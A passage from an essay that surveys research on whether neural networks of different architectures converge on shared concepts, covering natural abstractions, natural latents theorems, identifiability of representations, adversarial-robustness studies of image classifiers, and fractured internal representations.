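Effort is a better concept than electrons for testing the influence of architecture, because the architecture is part of what the concept describes. But the example is weaker than it was. A model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps on a harder problem, so a concept of effort would have at least something to describe in the model's own workings. A language model also has to predict what people write about effort, and representing *human* effort would help it do that. Yudkowsky's doubt still applies to whether the model would use that concept to describe itself.

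### Is it the family or the parts?

The *Neural Redshift* experiments of Teney and colleagues suggest that whole families, such as transformers and LSTMs, may be the wrong unit of comparison. The experiments mostly used multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Multiplying internal signals together raised the complexity of the functions computed by networks with random weights, while adding units to a layer had no effect. The activation function, the operation each unit applies to its summed input, mattered most. Teney and colleagues conclude that transformers inherit their bias from parts like these.

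If architecture decides what is simple, changing part of the architecture should change the bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, let an optimiser design the activation function. They represented the function as a chain of straight segments with adjustable bends, trained fresh networks with each version, and kept the changes that improved accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the optimiser started from ReLU and arrived at a smooth variant that engineers already use. When the same networks had to output the digit in a picture as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, the optimiser produced jagged functions that helped the networks make abrupt distinctions, and accuracy rose. On 16 tabular datasets, where MLPs usually do worse than decision trees, learned activation functions closed the gap. Learned functions could also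 steer a network towards different features of the same ambiguous images.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to transformers, redesigning the non-linear operations in both attention and the feed-forward layers. Some of the redesigned networks learned arithmetic tasks two to three times faster than the standard version. But a design tuned for one algorithmic task seldom helped with another unless the two were closely related, and many did worse than the standard transformer. On ordinary language, the gains were small but carried over from one collection of text to another.

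These results weaken any claim that transformers as a class have one set of concepts and recurrent networks another. If anything, they strengthen the claim that architecture decides what is simple, because the activation function is as much a part of the fixed design as attention is, and changing it alone can shift the bias. A shared bias toward low complexity also does not determine which simple function a network will learn. *Neural Redshift* found that different activation functions left distinctive patterns in a network's outputs that none of the paper's complexity measures captured.

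Hahn and Rofin attribute the 40-bit parity failure to averaging over positions, which distinguishes attention from recurrence, so activation functions are not obviously the cause here either. The language results offer the most support for convergence, because they suggest that much the same biases suit different bodies of text and that the standard design already comes close to supplying them.

### What a good starting point can replace

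A network's initial weights are another source of bias, besides data and architecture. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked whether the right initial weights could make different architectures learn alike. They trained 430 models of four kinds: MLPs, convolutional networks (CNNs), LSTMs and transformers.

Their method, meta-learning, practises on many small tasks in order to find a good place to start on the next one. From initial weights $\theta$, the network takes one training step on a few examples,

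$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta),$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ is the gradient of its error on those examples and $\alpha$ holds a separate step size for each weight. The procedure then adjusts both $\theta$ and $\alpha$ so that $\theta'$ does well on further examples of the same task. After thousands of tasks, the starting point itself embodies assumptions about what tasks are like.

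In the simplest experiment, the networks had to infer a logical rule, such as "red and striped", from a few labelled pictures of objects that varied in colour, shape, size and pattern. With ten examples and random initial weights, accuracy ranged from 78% for MLPs to 84% for CNNs. With learned initial weights, all four architectures scored between 93% and 95%.

Recognising handwritten letters was harder. The networks saw five examples of each of 20 characters from unfamiliar alphabets, then had to classify new examples of those characters, so guessing would score 5%. The middle column below shows their scores when the practice tasks used all 30 training alphabets, and the last column shows their scores when the tasks used only the ancient ones.

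| Architecture | Random start | Learned start, all alphabets | Learned start, ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

A learned initialization cut the transformer's deficit against the CNN from 62 percentage points to 5, but the LSTM's deficit grew slightly, from 65 points to 69. When the practice alphabets were less representative, the transformer fell far behind again, while the CNN lost little. The CNN's built-in assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears seems to have compensated for the less representative practice alphabets.

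In a third experiment, the networks learned to compute remainders. After training on divisors from 1 to 20, every architecture failed on divisors from 21 to 40, with mean squared errors above 50, compared with below 0.3 on the training divisors. The paper shows one LSTM whose predictions resembled the curves for divisors it had trained on, even though the examples it was given did not fit those curves.

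Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights. Their results support this for tasks like those a network was trained on, apart from the LSTM's trouble with letters. This favours the view that data override architecture, because the learned initial weights came from data and all four architectures were trained on the same tasks. Pretraining on huge collections of text may have a similar effect on language models, so that models of different design approach new problems with much the same assumptions. That is plausible, but this study did not test it. Architecture matters more when a problem is unlike the training tasks. The networks were also very small, and the researchers compared their accuracy, not their internal variables. A transformer and a CNN that both recognise a letter after five examples may still be relying on different features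 of it.

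## The case that convergence is real but conditional

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues found that their architectures performed most alike after training on representative tasks. The third position is that convergence on concepts in general depends on shared conditions like these. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, set it out in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026). He expects learners to reach the same concepts if they face similar data under similar pressures, try to do similar things, and have a limited range of workable solutions. If one of those conditions changes, some of the concepts may change too.

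### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Kulveit's model is convergent evolution. Sharks are fish, dolphins are mammals and ichthyosaurs were reptiles, yet all of them came to have much the same shape, because they had to swim fast without wasting energy and the same laws govern how water flows around any body. The shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and their bodies are quite different. Kulveit calls this kind of dependence contingency. (A fast squid is fairly streamlined too, so some of the convergence outlasts even a change of body plan.)

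An architecture is like a backbone in this comparison because the learner doesn't choose it and it limits which solutions the learner can reach. The squid also illustrates a case that Wentworth's argument about cost omits, where the same problem has a second good solution.

Some of the pressures Kulveit lists apply to any physical mind. Computation uses energy, so every mind has to economise, and it can do so by compressing what it knows. An atom-by-atom description of an apple would need about $10^{25}$ numbers. Treating the apple as a single object reduces this to a handful, such as its position and momentum. Kulveit therefore expects the concept of a body in space to turn up almost everywhere, even in video compression software. Arithmetic saves effort in a similar way, because a mind that knows 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for sheep and coins.

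He divides the shared environment into four levels. All minds in the universe share its physics. Some also share a scale. Human concepts centre on lengths of about a metre, times of about a second and masses of about a kilogram. Some share senses. An animal that relies on sonar or smell would learn different concepts from one that relies on sight. Systems that learn from human writing and pictures also share a human environment.

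The more of these levels two minds share, the more concepts they should have in common. Kulveit expects aliens to know arithmetic, geometry and causation from physics alone. If they also lived at our scale in similar surroundings, they would probably have categories like "liquid", "container", "tool" and "market". He expects them to share "apple", "money" and "promise" only if they studied Earth or trained on human data.

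Wentworth doesn't distinguish between levels in this way, but he also expects limited minds to use different parts of a common set of abstractions. Both hypotheses therefore allow for a sonar-using mind with no concept of blue. Only Kulveit's hypothesis allows two capable minds to study the same thing and divide it up in incompatible ways. Wentworth's rules this out because he posits a single discrete set of abstractions.

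Kulveit points out that his claim is the weaker one, so most evidence for natural abstractions fits it equally well. But evidence for his claim doesn't necessarily support natural abstractions, because agreement between similar learners does not show that the world supplied their concepts. His logic is right, but the claim that concepts *may* change with the architecture predicts little until someone specifies which architectural changes affect which concepts. Kulveit offers one worked example, from computer vision.

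### Turning an apple into a toaster

A person and an image classifier will usually agree that a photograph shows an apple. But someone with access to the network can calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase its score for "toaster", and repeat the step until the network classifies the picture as a toaster. The calculation is the one that training uses, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, and they normally require that

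$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. No value may move by more than about 3% of its range, so people still see an apple, perhaps with some faint noise.

Kulveit concludes that the network learned a somewhat different concept of an apple, which matches ours on ordinary photographs but diverges quickly under pressure. Differences between architectures do not seem to be the cause. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) notes that an attack designed for one network often works on networks with other architectures but has no comparable effect on people. Different networks therefore respond to some of the same patterns that people do not notice. The conditional view would predict this if convergence depends on conditions that networks share with each other but not with us.

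Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that one of these conditions is the kind of visual input networks receive. People learn to recognise a cat from a long stream of views that change as their eyes jitter and their distance from the cat varies, and the views at the edge of the visual field are blurred and less colourful. A classifier typically learns from sharp, labelled still photographs.

To bring the two closer, they took a ResNet-152, a standard convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs 32 pixels wide in 10 and 100 categories. They made copies of each photograph at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarged them to the same size. They also added random noise, shifted the copies by up to three pixels and slightly varied their contrast and colour. The network received all four copies at once, as 12 colour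 channels instead of the usual three, and gave a single answer.

They also trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer, and found that when an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still classified it as a dog. They combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest score for each category instead of the average. This makes it harder for one layer's large error to determine the result.

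Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that an ensemble of several such networks correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images under a standard suite of attacks. Ordinary networks scored close to zero at the same attack strength.

Kulveit was more interested in what the attacks looked like. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark contour and reusing the cloud's white as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. But for these pictures the researchers allowed changes of up to 128/255, 16 times the usual limit and enough to redraw much of an image.

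The size of the changes is only part of the explanation. Starting from a blank grey image, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures with the multi-resolution network and noise-like patterns with a standard one. Two other networks also classified an apple made with the multi-resolution network as an apple, but images made with either of those two worked only on the network used to make them. This is a small sign that concepts closer to human ones are also more widely shared.

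### The re-evaluation

The defense was less robust than claimed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained networks with the released code and attacked them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62% under the standard attacks and 11% under theirs, both within a perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 48% to 14%.

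The original attacks had failed largely because they followed the gradient, and both the random noise and CrossMax made the gradient a poor guide to the changes that would have worked. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and replaced CrossMax with a plain average while constructing the attack, then used the resulting images against the original network. They also tested the original evaluation method on a version of the network modified so that every image had a successful attack nearby. The method passed this test only 60% of the time.

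The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a bug let the changes accumulate over as many as 20 rounds, to a maximum of 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from their corrected version. Fort's own attack kept the changes within the intended limit and targeted a stronger network, leaving accuracy on CIFAR-100 above 20%. He called this figure preliminary, and it may still be less than half of the original 48%.

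Fort also showed a lecture audience two images with changes within the usual limit. The changes had switched the network's answer from house to road in one image and from sea to mountain in the other, and the audience made the same mistakes when choosing from a short list of categories. This is weak evidence because there were only two images and the list may have steered people's answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected their own successful attacks and found that some made recognisable changes, such as from cat to dog, while others apparently did not. Neither Fort nor Zhang and colleagues reported how often people would agree with the network's mistakes, and that rate is needed to support Kulveit's example.

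Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that if attacks on a network typically look meaningful to people, the network will also be hard to fool. The re-evaluation counts against this, because the network's gradients traced features recognisable to people, but small changes to the input still altered most of its answers. A network can evidently respond both to features people use and to others they do not notice. The multi-resolution input may have increased the overlap between the network's concepts and ours without making them coincide. Kulveit does not mention the re-evaluation, and his claim that the resulting concepts align "dramatically better" with human ones is too strong. The re-evaluation does not affect his claims about standard classifiers.

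It is also doubtful that this example concerns architecture. Kulveit says that human-like visual concepts depend on an architecture with some constraint of scale invariance. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan kept the ResNet's internal wiring and changed only its first and last layers and the way they combined the layers' answers. Stacking four resolutions is rather like giving the network different eyes, and Kulveit lists the senses as part of the environment.

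They also obtained recognisable images from unmodified networks by changing the attack. They built each alteration out of patches of many sizes, from the whole image down to single pixels, and added noise and jitter during the search. They applied this method to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and turned a portrait of Isaac Newton into a recognisable Albert Einstein by changing mainly the face. Ordinary networks therefore seem to have something close to human concepts, along with sensitivities that people lack.

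### Human instruments and human scales

The 2026 critique *An Ontology of Representations* traces agreement between networks to the human record of the world, extending the idea of shared conditions to all training data. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, at frame rates suited to human vision, and microphones record the range of sound that humans can hear. People then choose what to photograph, write down and keep. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would widen the coverage, but people also designed the instruments that produce these data, guided by their own theories and interests.

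Huh and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. Touch could convey the shapes of objects but not their colours, so systems with different sensors may never arrive at identical representations.

The critique also argues that data from every scale might not produce one set of concepts. Ray optics, which treats light as straight lines, predicts infinite brightness where rays come to a focus. Wave optics avoids the infinity, but physicists need further concepts to describe the patterns that form there. A system trained on data from all scales might therefore end up with a patchwork of representations. This is a better objection to a single shared model of reality than to natural abstractions, because an alien physicist might also need rays for one problem and waves for another.

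The argument about instruments is correct that agreement between today's networks cannot show where their concepts came from. It is less convincing as a reason to expect different instruments to produce different concepts. A camera that records only visible light can miss an infrared pattern, but it does not make the leaves of a tree move with the branch. Human choices can more easily create boundaries, such as the one between a tree and a shrub. The seven models in the Imperial College study agreed about matter far below human scale, so the limits of human eyesight cannot explain their agreement, though human theories may have shaped the data.

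### One fact or two

The first commenter under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* asked how concepts supplied by the world would differ from concepts that all learners under similar pressures adopt. The commenter thinks learners need to share only two pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that both are nearly universal. On this view, minds with different senses might have a few peculiar concepts but should still share many others. The commenter does doubt that the human concept of "good" is natural.

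If so, the two hypotheses may describe a single fact. Physical law is the reason computation takes resources and also the reason gases and apples are easy to summarise. Saying that efficient predictors converge because of shared pressures would then be the same as saying that they converge because of the world.

This answer works well for the gas. It does not cover concepts that learners reach only under some further shared condition, and the commenter accepts that the hypothesis would lose the strength that matters if it required more shared pressures. The remaining disagreement is about how many concepts need such conditions, and researchers can investigate that by changing one condition at a time. Another commenter expects the number to depend on the environment. Systems trained on chess would share many representations, but a strategy game like *Age of Empires* can be broken down in many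 ways, so the concepts a system formed would depend more on the path its learning took.

Kulveit describes concepts as clusters of things that lie close together in a space of properties. One commenter on the essay objected that closeness depends on the space. Colours that form a tight group when described by their red, green and blue components may scatter when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If an architecture determines which inputs a network treats as close, it could also determine which clusters the network finds.

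A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory does not need clusters. Suppose that each dot $z$ in a picture comes from one of two sources, $C$, and that a reversible function $g$ then warps the picture until no clusters remain. Even so,

$$I(C; g(z)) = I(C; z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, here the amount that a dot's position reveals about its source. Reversible warping removes none of this information, so the concept of two sources is still there to recover. But the defender admitted that in the example offered, recovering it was too hard for the human visual cortex. The equation leaves out how much computation the recovery takes, and that can depend on the architecture.

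## Whether networks that predict alike must share concepts

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every input but compute them differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this point about theories in general, which can make exactly the same testable predictions while describing quite different unobserved things. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which Quine's problem goes away. They think minds usually do converge in practice, citing among other things the success of grafting parts of one network onto another, but they wanted a guarantee.

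### Mediation and redundancy

Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a probabilistic model of the same environment. They observe at least two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models make identical predictions about them:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B].$$

Each agent uses a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly, to explain how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. If it is, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of hers, so her concept could be expressed in his terms.

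A latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent's value is known. For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between its early and later rolls. The early rolls help to predict the later ones only because they reveal the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

A latent is redundant if each part of the world determines it alone, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The paper's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph cut into small patches. Any one patch of the bicycle gives the colour away. (Colour probably does not mediate between the patches, since they also share the lighting and the line of the frame.)

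A natural latent both mediates between parts of a system and is redundant across them. Temperature is at least approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. It is redundant because measuring either chunk gives the same temperature. It mediates because, once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in the other.

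### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. In the exact case, $\Lambda'$ equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$, so these two quantities always agree. Once $\Lambda$ is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Independent quantities can be certain to agree only if neither varies, just as two dice rolled separately are certain to match only if both have the same number on every face. So fixing $\Lambda$ also fixes $\Lambda'$.

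Any latent that explains everything the photograph's patches have in common must therefore determine the bicycle's colour, even if the agent using it has no word for colour.

The result also holds approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches will give the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

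If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, since the set-up requires every agent's latent to explain the relation between them. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, which gives her the guarantee. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two are the same variable under different labels.

Natural latents are the only kind guaranteed to be translatable. $X_1$ trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, because someone who knows $X_1$ has nothing left to learn about it from $X_2$. Bob can therefore use $X_1$ as his latent or, by the same argument, $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is what redundancy means.

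The "only if" depends on Bob being free to use any latent that mediates, as a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Natural Latents* makes clear. A particular Bob may happen to use a latent that determines Alice's even though hers is not natural. Two networks with similar biases could share many concepts in this way, but the sharing would not be guaranteed.

The "if" half of the theorem is weaker than it seems. Suppose Bob's latent is $X_1$, the position and speed of every molecule in the first chunk of gas. Temperature is a function of $X_1$, but only in the way that it is a function of the raw data, and Bob may never calculate it. The theorem does not limit how hard the function is to compute. To conclude that Bob has the concept of temperature, we need a reason to think that his latent is small.

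A natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator. Wentworth and Lorell suggest as an intuition, without proof, that a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will therefore often end up representing it. This lends some support to the guess that a small fixed memory pushes a network towards abstractions. A recurrent network's hidden state mediates between the past and the future it predicts, whereas a transformer's mediator can be as large as the text. Transformers may also form compact summaries, but the theorem about mediators doesn't require them to.

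### Two bits that agree nine times in ten

Some environments contain no natural latent. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin toss and let $X_2$ be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Both bits are 0 in 45% of cases, both are 1 in another 45%, and they differ in the remaining 10%. Alice uses the first bit as her latent and Bob uses the second. Their predictions are identical and both latents mediate. Yet someone who knows Bob's latent is still uncertain about Alice's by

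$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

and the same holds in reverse.

Neither agent has overlooked a better choice. A redundant variable would have to be computable from either bit alone, and because the bits sometimes differ, only a constant qualifies. A constant doesn't explain why the bits usually agree. A third agent might imagine a hidden bit that both observed bits copy, each with an error rate of about 5%. This explanation treats the two observed bits alike and makes the same predictions, but seeing one observed bit still leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the hidden one.

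Architecture could determine which latent a network learns. A recurrent network that reads from left to right has to carry the first bit in its state to predict the second, while one that reads from right to left has to carry the second to predict the first. Both can learn the joint distribution perfectly, and no amount of further data from the same source would make their latents converge.

This disagreement is mild, since Alice's bit still predicts Bob's nine times out of ten. It also disappears when there are many copies of the same information. With 18 noisy copies of the hidden bit instead of two, divided into two groups of nine, a majority vote within either group gets the hidden bit wrong less than once in 20,000 cases. The hidden bit is now very nearly natural, and any latent that explains why the groups agree has to contain it. Trees are closer to the 18-copy case, because there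 are many similar ones. Architecture therefore has the most influence over concepts for which there are only a few imperfect clues.

### What architecture can do to the assumptions

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice's and Bob's predictions are exactly equal. Real networks rarely agree exactly, and differences in architecture can produce large disagreements. On 40-bit strings, LSTMs learn parity and transformers do not, so they share no predictive distribution to which the theorem could apply. Networks can also agree on their training data and disagree elsewhere.

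Alice and Bob must also share at least one way of dividing the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, like the patches of the photograph. But a digital photograph also divides into red, green and blue channels. A red bicycle and a yellow one look much the same in the red channel, so colour is not redundant across channels. The bicycle's outline, which no single patch shows, is usually visible in every channel. The choice of division therefore affects which concepts are candidates for being natural. Convolutional networks favour patches because they process small neighbourhoods, and a network with very different wiring might favour another division. However, the theorem requires only that an agent's latent mediate between the parts, whether or not the agent processes its input in those parts.

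Finally, a natural latent has to exist. An exact one exists between two parts of the world only if each part determines the value of some quantity and the parts are independent given that value. Once the environment and its division into parts are fixed, whether a natural latent exists does not depend on the learner or its architecture. Where none exists, as with the two bits, the learner's own biases have to determine its concepts.

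It is unclear how many everyday concepts meet the condition even roughly. Each part of the world must almost completely determine the value of the latent, which is a demanding requirement for a concept like "tree". Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to use a looser kind of latent, which can stay somewhat random even given all the observations. They believed they had proved that wherever this kind exists approximately, the strict kind does too. In an update to the post that accompanies the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, they report that the proof had "a fatal flaw" and that the problem is still open.

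### What equal predictions do guarantee

A different theorem applies directly to networks in common use and does not require redundancy. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider any model that assigns probabilities to labels, or to possible next words, in the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

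Here $f(x)$ is the network's final representation of the input $x$, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a list of $M$ numbers for each possible answer $y$. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, as do many image classifiers. The theorem makes no assumption about how the network computes $f$, so an LSTM and a transformer both qualify.

Suppose two such models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, give the same probabilities for every input. For any two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, the ratio of their probabilities is also the same in both. Taking the ratio cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

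$$\left(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B)\right)^\top f'(x) = \left(g(y_A) - g(y_B)\right)^\top f(x).$$

Each pair of answers gives one such equation. With $M$ pairs whose differences point in independent directions, the equations can be solved for $f'(x)$, giving $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. The two final representations therefore differ only by a linear transformation, which can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates but keeps straight lines straight.

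This requires at least $M + 1$ possible answers, and language models easily have enough. GPT-2's possible answers are roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its representation has on the order of a thousand numbers. The two models must also use the same $M$.

If two models predict identically and a linear classifier can read a concept from one model's final layer, another linear classifier can read it from the other's, whatever their architectures. Like matching kernels, the theorem does not establish whether concepts are discrete, because $A$ may mix them. It also covers only the final layer. Earlier layers could differ greatly, and extending the result to them is an unsolved problem.

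Roeder and colleagues found that trained networks came closer to this linear relation with more data, larger networks and more training. This gives some support to the view that scale overrides architecture, though the theorem covers only networks whose predictions match perfectly.

### Why nearly equal predictions guarantee much less

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that networks can make almost equal predictions without having almost linearly related representations. They measured the closeness of predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Ordinary training in effect minimises the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the data.

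The proof constructs two models. The possible labels can be pictured as arrows pointing outwards from the centre of a circle. The first model places each input near the arrow for its correct label. The second uses the same arrows but shuffles which label each arrow stands for, and moves the inputs along with their labels. Each input is still closest to its correct label in both models, but the labels have different neighbours, and no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the arrows makes both models assign higher probabilities to the same answers, so their predictions become almost identical. In a simulation, making the arrows six times as long reduced the divergence between the predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, stayed at about 0.001.

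The models still assign different probabilities to labels that are extremely unlikely under both. If one gives "ship" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a cat, and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference barely affects the KL divergence. But these tiny probabilities reveal which labels a network represents as similar.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in trained networks. They repeatedly trained the same ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with a two-dimensional final representation. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is a looser case than the theorem, because the networks' predictions were not close, with a divergence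 of about 1.1. With only two dimensions for ten categories, each category also has few possible neighbours, which probably made such rearrangements more likely. Still, both runs used the same architecture, so representations can differ in this way without a difference in architecture.

Whether the shuffled networks have different concepts depends on what counts as a concept. Both put trucks in a cluster of their own, so a function exists that translates one network's "truck" into the other's, which is enough for them to share the concept by the standard of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. But shuffling can make broader concepts harder to read. A linear probe can find "vehicle" if all the vehicles lie side by side on the circle, because one straight cut then separates them from the animals, but not if the vehicles are scattered among the animals.

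A stricter measure of agreement restores the guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. This measure is sensitive to differences on unlikely answers, because a drop in an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion changes the logarithm of that probability by about 7. The researchers prove that if the average squared difference between two models' logits is small enough, the models' final representations must be close to linearly related, whatever their architectures.

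KL divergence bounds the logit difference only if every answer's probability is at least some minimum $\tau$. In that case, the squared logit difference is at most $4(\log \tau)^2 / \tau$ times the divergence. A model with 50,000 possible answers cannot give every one a probability above 1/50,000, so $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000 and the multiplier is at least 23 million, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

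The researchers also tested student networks that learn by copying a teacher's predictions. They trained the teacher on artificial bird pictures so that a linear classifier could read both the class of bird and attributes such as crest colour from its final layer. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds better than the teacher, but a linear classifier recovered the attributes from them at a rate only slightly above the 3% expected from guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's logits did somewhat worse on the classes but far better on the attributes, where one version scored 17 percentage points below the teacher.

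Both kinds of student had the same architecture as the teacher. Only their training objectives differed, and this determined whether a human-readable concept survived in linear form. The result supports the challenge from architecture in one respect, since low error is clearly not enough to make two architectures share concepts. But it also weakens the challenge, because if the same architecture can end up with or without a concept, a difference found between two architectures may not be due to architecture at all.

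There is some evidence that larger networks avoid the problem in practice. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on an artificial task. The wider networks' predictions were more similar to one another, by a measure stricter than KL divergence, and so were their representations. However, the networks all had the same design and were at most 256 units wide.

### The same picture from different networks

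None of these guarantees covers the computation that leads up to the final layer. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks with effectively identical outputs and found very different computations inside them.

Each network draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. The complete picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel. The researchers could also plot each internal neuron's response at every pixel as a picture, and so see how the network built the final image.

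Their main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a screen of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered one that performed the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

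The two networks output skulls that look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

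The paper calls the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. They are fractured because the network has separate machinery for things that could share a single mechanism, such as the two sides of the face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. The opposite is a unified factored representation. The researchers checked whether the trained network was equally orderly when viewed along different axes, as it could be if its activations were only rotated. The disorder remained along the other axes they tried and along random directions of change in the weights.

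Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later versions inherited the symmetry, whereas the other network was trained by gradient descent to match the skull directly. Architecture does not explain the difference, because both networks had the same wiring. A preference for simple functions does not explain it either, because the two networks compute practically the same function and are therefore equally simple by any measure based only on inputs and outputs. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that unified representations are rare among all those that solve a given problem, so a method that does not select for them is unlikely to find one. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional training objective intended to encourage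 them.

The experiment shows that two networks can have the same architecture and behaviour but different internal variables. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the paper examines only three Picbreeder images in depth, the skull and two others, and people had picked all three out of a vast number of shapeless blobs. People also guided every step of the breeding, which may be why the evolved networks' parts correspond so well to features that people recognise.

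The evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that wider training may have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, but then only an examination of the model's internals, not better behaviour, could count against their hypothesis. They cite one such examination, which found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board with many narrow rules about particular squares.

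The skull is also not a counterexample to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Their latents describe what an agent is uncertain about, and a network that draws one fixed picture has no uncertainty to describe. If the network had to draw many different skulls, the left side of each would largely determine the right, and the shape the two sides share would be close to a natural latent. A network with limited capacity could then save some of it by representing that shape once instead of twice. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, and eventually trillions, but leave this to future work. They think the network might eventually discover symmetry, or might keep the same kind of internal patchwork while drawing more skulls.

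## How to test whether two networks share a concept

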